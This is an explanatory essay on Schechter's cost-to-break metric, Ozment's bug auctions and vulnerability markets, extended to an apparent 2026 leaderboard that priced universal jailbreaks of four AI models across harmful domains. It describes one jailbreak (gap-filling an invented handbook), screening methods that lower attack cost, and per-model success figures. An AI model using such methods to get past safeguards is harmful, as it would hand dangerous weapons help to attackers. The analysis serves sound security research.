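# Schechter's cost-to-break metric and the price of an AI jailbreak

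## Schechter's proposal: measure security by what it costs to break

Cost to break measures a computer system's security as the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding a flaw and using it to break in. Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard University, proposed it in 2002 as a way to compare software products. He also proposed using a market to measure it, in which a company offers money for flaws and sees what price gets people to report them. He developed the idea in a 2004 doctoral thesis, *Computer Security Strength and Risk*. Companies that build AI models now have a similar problem, because they train their models to refuse dangerous requests and outsiders look for ways around the refusals. The companies' rewards and researchers' estimates both give dollar figures for what that search costs. Schechter wrote about packaged software, so applying his measure to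 AI models is an analogy, and how well it holds depends on what each of these figures measures.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws in a product. An AI model's safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, for instance with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input technique that gets the model to give that help anyway. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes one that presents a passage from an invented technical handbook with gaps in a late chapter, which the model has to fill with the harmful material. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each bounty or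 test sets its own threshold for "most".

### Why buyers could not pay for security

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Schechter argued that developers of packaged software gave security a low priority because it won them no customers. Customers could not tell which of two complex products was harder to break into, and industry experts had only crude rules of thumb. He took the strong sales of firewalls as evidence that people would pay for security when they understood what they were getting. He did not suspect collusion among sellers, because one company dominated the market and its competitors badly wanted some way to stand out.

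Some sellers advertised the number of security features in their products. Rivals soon copied the features, and every seller kept calling its product "the most secure". Developers spent time adding half-tested features instead of making the existing code sound. Oracle, the database company, promoted its products as "unbreakable", but people then reported new vulnerabilities in them.

Economists call this kind of market a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's work on used cars. Andy Ozment, a Cambridge researcher who later redesigned Schechter's scheme, gives an example in his dissertation, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007). A city has 20 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 20 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realize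 this and offer $1,000, so only bad cars are sold. A software company that has spent heavily on careful engineering is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

Existing measures of security did not help much. Ozment (2004) reviewed several of them in *Bug Auctions*. A program's size and complexity give some hint of how many flaws it contains, but complexity is itself hard to measure. The number of repaired vulnerabilities depends partly on how many people use the program, and it is available only after the program has been in use for a while. Effort spent on security is also an unreliable measure, because it does not always make a program more secure.

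### The definition and its source in cryptography

Schechter defined cost to break as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in a system. "Lowest" means that only the cheapest attacker counts. If one person can break in for $500, it doesn't matter that a hundred others would need a million. "Expected" means the cost is averaged over good and bad luck, so it includes searches that find nothing. The definition covers both finding the flaw and building a working exploit.

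Schechter credited cryptography with the idea. Cryptographers judge a cipher's strength by estimating what an adversary would spend to break it with the cheapest current tools and the best known techniques. A defender can then make the same cost-benefit calculation as the adversary. The encryption company RSA went further and offered rewards of up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. In Schechter's view, the offer set a reassuring lower bound on the cost of breaking the system. It may also have helped bring the whole industry to adopt RSA's standard, even though other systems rested on more rigorous assumptions.

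The cost of breaking a cipher is easier to estimate than the cost of breaking an operating system, because cryptographers know the best available attack on a cipher and can price the computing time. With ordinary software, nobody knows in advance which flaw an attacker will find, so the cost can't be calculated by adding up expenses. Schechter's answer was to offer people money and observe what they would do for it.

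L. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram had already suggested putting a price on vulnerabilities at a workshop in 2000. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, credit them with the first proposal for a vulnerability market. In *Pricing Security* (2004), the later version of their paper, Camp and Wolfram treat insecurity much as environmental economists treat pollution, as an externality, or a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. A market in vulnerability credits could make the responsible parties bear that cost.

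Schechter objected that the credits were hard to denominate, because the harm a vulnerability does depends on the machine. Camp and Wolfram had suggested measuring it by the compromised computer's processing power, but the computer's network connection or the information on it might matter far more. He also thought the public would find it too intrusive for the government to penalize people who failed to secure their home computers. His own scheme didn't need the government, because anyone can offer money for a flaw in a product, with or without the manufacturer's consent.

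### An upper bound for the rival, a lower bound for oneself

To show that its product is the more secure one, a company needs two figures, and Schechter proposed obtaining each through a different purchase.

The company offers a reward for the first report of a vulnerability in the rival's product that includes a working exploit. Suppose a tester accepts $100. Schechter reasoned that a criminal could have bought the same exploit from that tester for the same amount. The rival product's cost to break is therefore at most $100, and probably less, since the tester might have accepted less.

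The company offers a fixed reward, say $250, for every distinct vulnerability that anyone reports in its own product. It repairs each flaw and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who expects to find a flaw for less than $250 can make money by looking for one, and anyone who has found one earns more from the company than from a criminal who bids less. When the reports have stopped and the company has repaired every flaw it knows of, it can claim a cost to break of at least $250. Schechter considered the worry that a tester might sell one exploit cheaply to several buyers. He answered that any of those buyers could then collect the full reward from the company, provided that it accepts anonymous reports.

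The figures come from a hypothetical example by Ozment. The rival's product costs no more than $100 to break and the company's own costs at least $250, so the company has shown that its product is stronger without knowing the exact cost for either. The claim holds until the rival fixes the flaw. If the rival learned of every exploit the company bought, the company would be paying for its competitor's security work, so Schechter added a trusted third party. It confirms that the exploit works and that the company paid the stated price, and it keeps the flaw secret from the rival. The seller signs a confidentiality agreement. This secrecy leaves a flaw open in a product that other people are using for as long as the company wants its advertisement to stay true.

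The upper bound rests on an actual sale, which is solid evidence, but it also assumes that a criminal could have bought the exploit at the same price. That assumption is doubtful because many testers would sell to a software company but not to a thief. In a companion paper that Ozment quotes, Schechter argues that testers will be wary of criminal buyers because a criminal can be sure a tester won't resell an exploit only by getting rid of the tester. If he is right, $100 is a cap only on what a respectable buyer pays, and a criminal might have to offer much more or search for a flaw directly.

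Luck is another complication, because an ordinary user may stumble on a flaw and sell it for $100 when a deliberate search would have cost thousands. The sale then sets an upper limit on the price of obtaining an exploit, but the expected cost of discovering one remains unknown. Schechter and Smith describe cost to break as the cost of acquiring a means of breaking in, which fits a purchase better than the original definition does.

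The lower bound is weaker because an unclaimed reward could mean either that a thousand skilled people have searched in vain or that nobody has tried. Ozment responds in his dissertation that the measure corrects itself, since a high price attracts more searchers, so a price that stays high is reliable. That holds only if people who can find flaws hear about the offer and think it worth their time. Someone who expects to spend $240 on a search will probably not bother for $250, and Ozment notes that transaction costs and risk make the unclaimed reward only an approximation.

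The company will also never hear about some flaws, because a finder who can steal more than the reward, or sell the exploit to criminals for more, has no financial reason to report them. An unclaimed $250 reward is therefore poor evidence that a product guarding millions of dollars is secure, and the bound is most believable where the reward is large compared with what a break-in would yield. The bound can also suddenly stop holding when someone discovers a new kind of vulnerability or builds a better tool for finding the old kinds.

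### Why the reward should rise

A fixed reward can be an expensive way to learn the cost to break, because the company has to choose the amount before it knows that cost. If it offers $1,000 per flaw on a program full of flaws that take $50 of work to find, it pays $1,000 for each one.

Schechter proposed inviting the public to test the product for a reward that starts low and rises over time. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $100 of effort and the next most efficient tester needs $180. The first tester would like to wait for the reward to grow, but once it passes $180, the second can profit by reporting the flaw first. The flaw should therefore sell for between $100 and $180, and the company pays roughly what the work costs. The prices paid for the most recent reports then serve as an estimate of the cost to break.

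Schechter's companion paper, *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), applies the same reasoning to defects in general, measuring quality by the market price of finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect. Ozment describes the design in more detail. After each successful claim, the reward falls back to a minimum and begins to climb again, which saves money but slows reports. Schechter also expected the most obvious flaws to be reported first, and these are the ones that users and attackers are most likely to run into.

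The metric depends on competition among testers. A tester who is confident of having no rival can let the reward climb for months, and the final price will then reflect the tester's patience more than the product's security.

### One exploit, many victims

To judge whether a product is secure enough, a buyer also needs to know how much an adversary could gain by breaking it. Schechter's 2002 paper gives the rule of thumb that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who is after money. A footnote adds the condition that the adversary cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts, because ten thefts of $100 would pay back the $1,000.

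With packaged software that condition usually fails, because thousands of organisations run the same program and one exploit may open all of them. Schechter and Smith worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who can use it again. They begin with a serial thief, who robs one victim after another until someone notices how the break-ins work and the manufacturer repairs the flaw. In slightly simplified notation:

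- L is the loot from a successful theft, and s is the probability that a theft succeeds.
- F is the punishment in dollars, and c is the probability of conviction for a given theft.
- d is the probability that a given theft exposes the exploit, so that the defenders can close the hole.

Each theft brings an expected profit of sL − cF. The thief can go on to another theft with probability 1 − d, to a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. The sum of that series is 1/d, which gives the exploit a total value of

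E = (sL − cF) / d.

Suppose a thief attacking the $100 target always succeeds and is never convicted. If one theft in ten exposes the exploit, it is worth 100/0.1, or $1,000, which is the break-even point in Schechter's footnote. If only one theft in fifty exposes it, it is worth $5,000, and a cost to break of $1,000 does not deter the thief. Schechter and Smith conclude from the formula that doubling the chance of detection halves the exploit's value, even if the police never catch anyone. They also conclude that halving the chance that a theft succeeds cuts the value by at least half, because the expected punishment stays the same.

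They also consider a parallel thief, who automates the attack and hits many victims before anyone can repair the flaw. Each additional victim adds loot but also adds some risk of losing the whole haul, so the thief keeps adding victims only while the expected gain from the next one outweighs the added risk to everything already collected. If every victim holds $100 and adds one percentage point of risk, the best plan is to attack about 50 of them. This gives the thief an even chance of getting away with $5,000, for an expected profit of $2,500. When all the victims rely on the same packaged defences, each further victim adds very little risk, so more targets are worth attacking.

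A single organisation therefore cannot judge its safety by comparing the cost to break with the value of its own assets. Schechter and Smith allow that simple comparison for insiders, who typically commit one crime against one target. It works badly for terrorists, who can reuse an exploit as thieves do but gain from the damage itself, whether or not they steal anything. In Ozment's strict version of the rule, an unclaimed reward shows that a product is safe for information whose total value, across all customers and installations, is no greater than the reward. For any popular product, the total will almost certainly be greater. He still thought the measure useful, partly because attackers have trouble turning access into cash, but mostly because buyers can use it to compare products.

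### Strength and risk

The title of Schechter's thesis pairs strength with risk. A project poster he co-authored the following year, *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), explains the difference. In the poster, the security risk of running a program depends on the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack, the risk they take in attacking, and the time, effort and other resources a successful attack requires. Security strength is only the last of these factors, the one that a market for vulnerabilities can measure.

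A bank and a hobbyist who run the same program in the same way get the same strength from it. The bank's risk is much higher, because more people want to rob it and they stand to gain more. Risk can also rise while strength stays the same, for instance when a program becomes popular and attracts more attackers. If the analogy holds for AI models, the price of a jailbreak reflects the work of getting past the safeguards, but not how many people want to do so or what they could do afterwards. Schechter wrote in *Toward econometric models of the security risk from remote attacks* (2005) that researchers had managed to estimate the likelihood of attack for simpler threats such as burglary and car theft, but could not do the same for computer systems until someone could measure their strength.

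## Ozment's bug auction: how the reward works and how it can mislead

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment argued that Schechter's vulnerability market is an auction with one buyer and many sellers. The producer is the only buyer that matters, because only the producer can repair the program. The testers are the sellers, and the price rises until one of them accepts it.

### One buyer and many sellers

In a Dutch auction, the seller names a very high price and lowers it steadily until a buyer accepts. In Schechter's scheme, the buyer starts with a low reward and raises it until a tester accepts. Ozment compared this with sealed bids, which the buyer can open only at intervals, and open bidding, which needs a pause after each bid so that rivals can respond. During either wait, a tester could sell the flaw to a criminal. Testers can claim a rising reward at any time, and they can't tell from it how many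 rivals they have.

The accepted price can differ from the cost of the work because a tester who has found a flaw gains by waiting. Auction theorists have shown that the common formats produce the same price on average only if, among other conditions, the bidders' valuations all come from the same range of possibilities. Ozment thought this condition would fail because testers live in different countries and value their time differently. The tester with the lowest costs may then wait too long and lose the sale to someone with higher costs. So even if everyone is honest, the price may not match the cost to break.

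### The SecureCompany example

Ozment illustrates the auction with an invented firm, SecureCompany, which tests its product before putting it on sale. The reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour. (The paper gives the rate as $1 a day, but its sums work only with an hourly rate.) A security flaw earns the full reward and an ordinary quality defect earns a tenth of it. A tester who reports a quality defect after ten hours therefore gets a tenth of $110, or $11, and the reward drops back to $100. Two months later, after 14 days without a report, the reward stands at

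100 + (1 × 24 × 14) = $436.

SecureCompany then puts the product on sale and starts again at $250, this time for security flaws only. Testers report four flaws and then nothing for 32 days, which brings the reward to

250 + (1 × 24 × 32) = $1,018.

The company tells the trade press that nobody has claimed the $1,018, and sales increase dramatically.

That figure depends on how fast the company raises the reward as well as on the product. At $1 a day, the same 32 days without a claim would have left the reward at $282, and at $10 an hour it would have reached $7,930. When the reward climbs quickly, people also have no time to plan a search at the higher price. An unclaimed reward is better evidence when it has stayed at roughly the same level for months.

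A producer can estimate the cost of the auction in advance with Ozment's formula:

budget = (r × t) + (v × R₀)

Here r is the rate of increase, t the duration, v the expected number of flaws and R₀ the starting reward. The reward climbs from R₀ again after each report, and these climbs together last as long as the auction, so they add r × t to the bill no matter when reports arrive. Each flaw also adds the starting reward. A 90-day auction at $1 an hour lasts 2,160 hours. With 20 flaws and a starting reward of $100, the budget is $2,160 + $2,000 = $4,160, or $208 per flaw. If testers find 40 flaws, the bill rises to $6,160 but the average price falls to $154. A low average price therefore means that reports came in quickly, either because the product had many flaws or because many people were looking.

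### Who checks the reports and holds the money

A producer could take a report, claim it already knew about the flaw, and refuse to pay. Schechter therefore had the trusted third party handle the producer's own rewards too. The third party verifies each report, ranks its severity, pays the tester and keeps the tester's name secret. It knows the product less well than the producer, so every report has to include a program that exploits the flaw. Testers may also have to pay a small fee for each report, which discourages frivolous ones.

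Ozment added escrow. The producer promises to keep the auction open until testers have claimed a minimum sum or a minimum period has passed, and the third party holds that sum in the meantime. The producer gets back any money left at the end of the period.

The producer publishes one reward and pays a fraction of it for each class of flaw, which avoids paying a large sum for a trivial one. In Ozment's illustration, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control earns the whole reward, one that gives extra privileges to somebody already using the machine earns four fifths, and a fault in the user interface earns a tenth. Any valid report resets the reward, because defects are often related. The published figure is therefore harder to interpret, since a minor report can lower a reward that nobody had claimed for the most serious flaws.

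### Resale, collusion and cheating

A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the same flaw to criminals before the producer fixes it. Ozment thought Schechter had dismissed this problem too easily. A reward draws more people into searching, so it could make a product less safe for a time. Ozment's remedy is to withhold part of the reward if attacks using the flaw appear before the repair does. This deters resale only if the withheld part exceeds the resale price. If SecureCompany withholds half of its $1,018 reward, the tester risks losing $509 and still gains by selling to a criminal for $600. The producer can't withhold the whole reward, because then nobody would report flaws that were already circulating on the black market.

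Testers might also agree to report nothing until the reward reaches a certain level, which would make the product look stronger than it is. Ozment's defence is to keep the number of testers secret. A group that doesn't know who else is searching can't be sure of controlling the price, and it has trouble punishing a member who breaks the agreement. The producer still needs a rough count to set the reward sensibly, so testers who register early with the third party would pay a lower fee. An official discussion group would help testers learn the product but also make it easier for them to collude.

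Collusion with an employee pushes the price the other way. An engineer can plant a subtle flaw, have a friend report it and share the reward, which makes the product look weaker than it is. Ozment suggests legal penalties and sting operations in which the producer's security staff pose as testers and try to tempt engineers into colluding, but he does not expect these measures to remove the risk. The risk exists without an auction too, since a competitor can bribe an engineer, but an auction makes the fraud easier to profit from.

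The producer can cheat too, by having an accomplice report a planted bug to reset the price when the reward grows uncomfortably large. Ozment relies mainly on reputation to prevent this, because the reset lowers the figure the producer advertises and adds another flaw to its public record. The trick may not save much money either, since testers waiting for a certain price will probably keep waiting. Escrow makes it riskier, because the accomplice has to deal with the third party and the producer has to explain the returned money in its accounts. These deterrents are weak against a producer that no longer cares about its reputation.

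Ozment argued that the producer had no workable way to manipulate the auction at its customers' expense. A reset does hurt the producer's advertising, but the producer could avoid one by buying reports privately for slightly more than the public reward. The reward would then keep climbing while people were still finding flaws.

### Entry costs and the expense of a standing offer

Testers have to learn a product before they can look for its flaws, and that takes effort whether or not they find anything. Ozment cites a result from auction theory that one extra bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than careful tuning of the rules. He would therefore open with a high reward to attract testers, promise a minimum duration so that they can spread the effort of learning over several finds, and credit them publicly. The high opening reward uses up the budget faster, and it may still not be enough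 to attract testers. A developer who commented on Schneier's *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005) wrote that even a guaranteed $100 per bug left too much uncertainty to justify spending any significant time.

The offer can also become expensive. A company that advertises security worth $20,000 must pay at least that for every new flaw, so 30 reports would cost it at least $600,000. Ozment expected a surge of reports just after a product goes on sale, when customers begin to use it in ways the testers hadn't thought of. The company also starts paying for reports it used to get free, and every repair may make the product look less secure to customers. Ozment had no complete remedy. Longer testing before the sale would reduce later claims, but few companies can delay a sale until testers stop finding flaws.

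Checking worthless reports costs money as well. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Automated submissions had risen sharply, and most were invalid. A cost model in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the checking cost per genuine flaw by dividing the cost of checking one report by the share of reports that are genuine. If a check costs $50 and one report in 50 is genuine, the company spends $2,500 on checking for each real flaw, before it pays any reward. Schechter's submission fee would shift some of that cost to the senders, though it might also deter honest newcomers.

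### Rescorla's objection

All of this assumes that finding and repairing flaws makes software safer. Rescorla questioned that assumption in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which Ozment discussed in the same year. When a producer publishes a repair, criminals learn about the flaw and attack the many machines whose owners haven't installed the repair. If the finder had kept quiet, perhaps no criminal would have discovered the flaw.

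Let D be the damage that follows disclosure, S the damage that criminals do while only they know of the flaw, and p the probability that they rediscover it if the finder stays silent. Disclosure costs D for certain, and silence has an expected cost of p(S + D). Disclosure therefore reduces the damage only if

p(S + D) > D.

Suppose that D is $1,000,000 and S is $200,000. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 83%.

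To estimate that chance, Rescorla used a public database of vulnerabilities to check whether discoveries slow down as a program ages. If they do, people are using up the supply of flaws, and a given flaw is fairly likely to be found again. He found only weak evidence of a slowdown. On the most favourable reading, it would take about two and a half years to find half of a program's flaws, and the supply may not have been shrinking at all. He concluded that the evidence did not show that looking for flaws improves security enough to justify the effort.

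In his model, every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, and he acknowledged that his data were poor. He limited the argument mainly to routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and noted that the balance could change if a producer can repair a flaw without revealing it.

Ozment replied a year later with *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which examined the flaws for which Microsoft's security bulletins credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws, or 7.7%, counting only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was still working on the repair. That refutes the idea that rediscovery is negligible. The rate is well below the 83% in the example above, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because criminals in that example would have had years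 to find the flaw. Ozment also found signs that the supply of flaws in an old version of the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. Ozment and Schechter later confirmed the decline with more data, but found that it started later and was slower.

If Rescorla is right, the auction can still measure and compare products' security and help with testing before a product goes on sale. The cost to break can be high even if the supply of flaws never runs out. But testers would have little fear that a rival might report the same flaw first, so a rising reward would no longer push them to sell early. And if the reward is higher than the cost of a search, the reports never stop, so the company keeps paying and never gets the period without reports that it wants to advertise.

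### What software companies did

For several years a small firm called iDefense was the only buyer of vulnerability reports, according to Greenstadt and colleagues. A second buyer, TippingPoint, appeared in 2005, and larger companies soon bought both firms. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* describes how iDefense paid finders and passed the information on to its own clients. The price therefore depended on what early warning was worth to those clients. CIO Insight's *Bug Brokers* describes a broker called WSLabi that planned auctions in which buyers would bid against each other for a flaw. Such bidding pushes the price towards what the flaw is worth to buyers, whereas in Ozment's auction the sellers compete, which pushes the price towards the cost of finding the flaw.

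The largest prices in the trade can't be read as the cost of finding a flaw. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways of breaking into an iPhone through flaws unknown to Apple, and up to $3 million for ways of breaking into the Chrome browser. Pesoli and colleagues stress that such offers pay for exclusive, reliable, working access. The price also reflects scarcity, legal risk and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to reach the same target.

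Software companies mostly adopted bounties with published price lists, which they revise occasionally rather than raise by the hour. Google's main bounty kept roughly the same rewards from 2013 until July 2024, when the company raised them by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after the change. Reports of genuine vulnerabilities rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, although the statistical tests did not firmly establish that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. The change was clearer for high-value flaws. Experienced researchers turned to them, and a few very productive newcomers joined. Other large bounties hadn't raised their rewards at the time, so Google's had become relatively more attractive. The results of a given reward therefore depend partly on what the same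 researchers could earn elsewhere.

Apple currently pays rewards of $1,000 to $2 million. The top reward is for taking control of the kernel, the core of a device's operating system, over a network without the user doing anything. If the attack needs some action by the user, the reward is up to $1 million. Running code inside one part of the Safari browser earns up to $10,000. Apple grades the reward by what the researcher can demonstrate. For some categories, the researcher has to capture a "Target Flag", a marker built into the operating system that proves how much control the exploit achieved. Apple can check the flag automatically and approve payment before it has repaired the flaw. This makes the grading less arbitrary, although Apple still judges the submissions it pays for.

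Apple (2025) said its new rewards were meant to encourage advanced research on the parts of its systems that matter most, and it doesn't use them to measure security. Apple also said that spyware attacks on iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop, but it did not derive that figure from its bounty. Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded programs on Macs, had been part of the bounty since 2020, and nobody had reported a complete bypass that needed no action from the user. Schechter would have advertised the unclaimed reward as a lower bound on the cost to break, whereas Apple offered $100,000 to get more people to look for a bypass.

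## FAR.AI's leaderboard: a calculated dollar cost for jailbreaking AI models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research group founded in Berkeley, published dollar estimates of what it costs to jailbreak four leading AI models. Its researchers ran many attacks, recorded what they cost, and calculated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They held no auction and bought no jailbreaks. Their approach is close to the cryptographers' method, which Schechter thought unworkable for ordinary software. FAR.AI could use it because its researchers fixed the list of attacks beforehand, but that choice also limits what the figures mean.

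### The tests

The four models were Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. The researchers combined more than 60 jailbreak techniques into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer, a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assembled the other 500.

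FAR.AI tested the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and the other half make the harmful purpose clear. FAR.AI counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%), which was possible only by succeeding on both kinds of request.

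Trying every candidate on every request and every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI used three rounds. The first round took 240,000 attempts and tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least four were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on the full 72.

An automated grader checked whether each response complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The misses make models look harder to jailbreak than they are. If they were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test.

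This matters most in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. The grader may be part of the reason FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model, but it is probably not the whole reason. When the researchers sent the biological requests without any jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini responded, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Both services blocked far fewer requests in the other domains. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that developers had all started with biology and had had more time to improve those safeguards.

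### Average spending and modelled cost

FAR.AI's simpler estimate divides the money it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The average was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Grok in the cyber domain, it was only $24. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), described $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. That overstates the result, since $58 is an average and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology.

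A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also modelled an attacker who tries the candidates in random order and stops once one works well enough. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. A candidate that passes gets a longer test of 103 attempts in all, and the search ends when one succeeds on at least 75% of them. FAR.AI chose 103 because that many attempts can distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. It calculated each candidate's chance of passing the longer test from its measured success rate, without running the test itself.

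The cost is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidates tried, times the attempts per candidate. In slightly simplified notation:

cost = p × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

- p is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and the developer's charges.
- s is the average chance that a candidate survives the screening.
- N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests.
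- R is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screening. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. If 60 of the 1,500 candidates would pass both tests, the attacker tests about 25 to find one. With a near-duplicate correction of 1.5, the cost is 0.20 × 17.5 × 25 × 1.5, or about $131.

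The correction is debatable. FAR.AI reasons that ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. But someone who picks at random from this particular list will find one of the ten successes just as quickly whether or not the ten are similar. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different list, who might never think of the one idea that works.

FAR.AI also calculated the cost for an attacker who skips the screening and gives every candidate the full test:

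| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening makes the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper, so the price depends heavily on the attacker's method. The two estimates can also rank domains differently. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average spending but its most expensive by modelled cost. The modelled cost gives less weight than the average does to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely reach 75%.

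FAR.AI's headline claim that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300 is based on average spending, but the modelled cost of jailbreaking Gemini is above $300 in every domain.

### What zero successes can prove

No candidate was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI replaced the zero using the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut. If a share q of all possible candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n failures in a row, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than 3/n.

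The limit for 1,500 candidates is 3/1,500, or one in 500, so an attacker would expect to try at least 500 candidates to find one that works. FAR.AI put the cost of that search at more than $14,200. This is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If one candidate in 500 works, there is about a 10% chance of finding one among the first 53. The rule also assumes independent random draws, but a person chose a third of FAR.AI's candidates, and many candidates shared techniques, so the 1,500 failures are weaker evidence than 1,500 unrelated ones would be.

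FAR.AI lists the same $14,200 for every model and domain where no jailbreak succeeded, including biology for Grok and Gemini. This is odd because the formula includes the price per attempt, which varies by developer. The figure is also the same with and without screening. At 103 attempts for each of 500 candidates, $14,200 is about 28 cents an attempt. At that price, an attacker who dropped nearly every candidate after eight attempts would spend only about $1,100. FAR.AI does not explain why the figure is uniform. It is best read as one rough limit for the whole study, and it can't be used to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to jailbreak.

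It also weakens the claim of a more than hundredfold gap between models. FAR.AI's announcement compared $58 with more than $14,000, but the first figure is average spending and the second is a modelled limit. With modelled costs for both, the gap is at least 139-fold for Grok's chemical domain and at least 24-fold for Gemini's cyber domain. If the right limit for an attacker who screens is nearer $1,100, these gaps shrink to about 11-fold and 2-fold. The ranking is more secure than the ratio, because Grok always came out cheapest, followed by Gemini, when FAR.AI varied the settings of its cost model.

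FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as developers release them. Some newer models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often attacks succeed instead of what they cost. In November 2026, a single attempt at chemical misuse had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. At 1.4%, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average to get one harmful answer. That isn't enough to calculate FAR.AI's cost to jailbreak, because the successes may not come from one reusable jailbreak.

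### A cap on the cost to break, but no floor

Schechter's cost to break is the lowest expected cost for anyone, so any one attacker's expected cost is an upper limit on it. If someone with FAR.AI's tools can expect to jailbreak Grok in the chemical domain for $102, Grok's cost to break in that domain is at most $102 plus the cost of the tools.

FAR.AI left out the cost of building the tools, and said that for attackers who don't have them, its figures show relative difficulty rather than an absolute price. Suppose an engineer needs two weeks to build similar tools, at $2,500 a week. The first jailbreak then costs $5,102, but the average falls to about $202 if the engineer finds 50. An attacker could also manage with much less than FAR.AI built, since only a researcher needs 360 requests and a validated grader, and some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories that anyone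 can find in about 15 minutes.

The true cost may well be below the cap. FAR.AI calculated that testing candidates on three requests instead of eight lowers Gemini's median cost across the domains from $393 to $285, and Grok's from $164 to $122. An attacker with the same tools could therefore spend less than the one FAR.AI modelled. A criminal with five questions also doesn't need proof that a jailbreak works on three quarters of a domain. Gleave acknowledged that a jailbreak aimed at one crucial question could do a lot of harm, although finding a new one for every question is usually harder.

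A failed search does not establish a minimum cost, because a more skilful attacker may succeed for less. In the study, the red-teamer's 500 candidates produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, while the 1,000 random candidates produced 63 and 18. Per candidate, the red-teamer's list was about 12 times as productive against Grok and 26 times as productive against Gemini. The red-teamer had to spread the candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies, so even this list was not the best an expert could do.

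FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. These cost more per search but can succeed where a fixed list fails. According to Gleave, FAR.AI's own specialists need weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models. At $5,000 a week, three weeks of work would cost $15,000 in wages, which a count of the developer's charges would leave out. The UK AI Security Institute has measured experts' time instead. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute had broken every system it tested, and that the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. So Claude and GPT have a finite cost to break, but it can't be determined from the leaderboard.

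### Why the figures are not market prices

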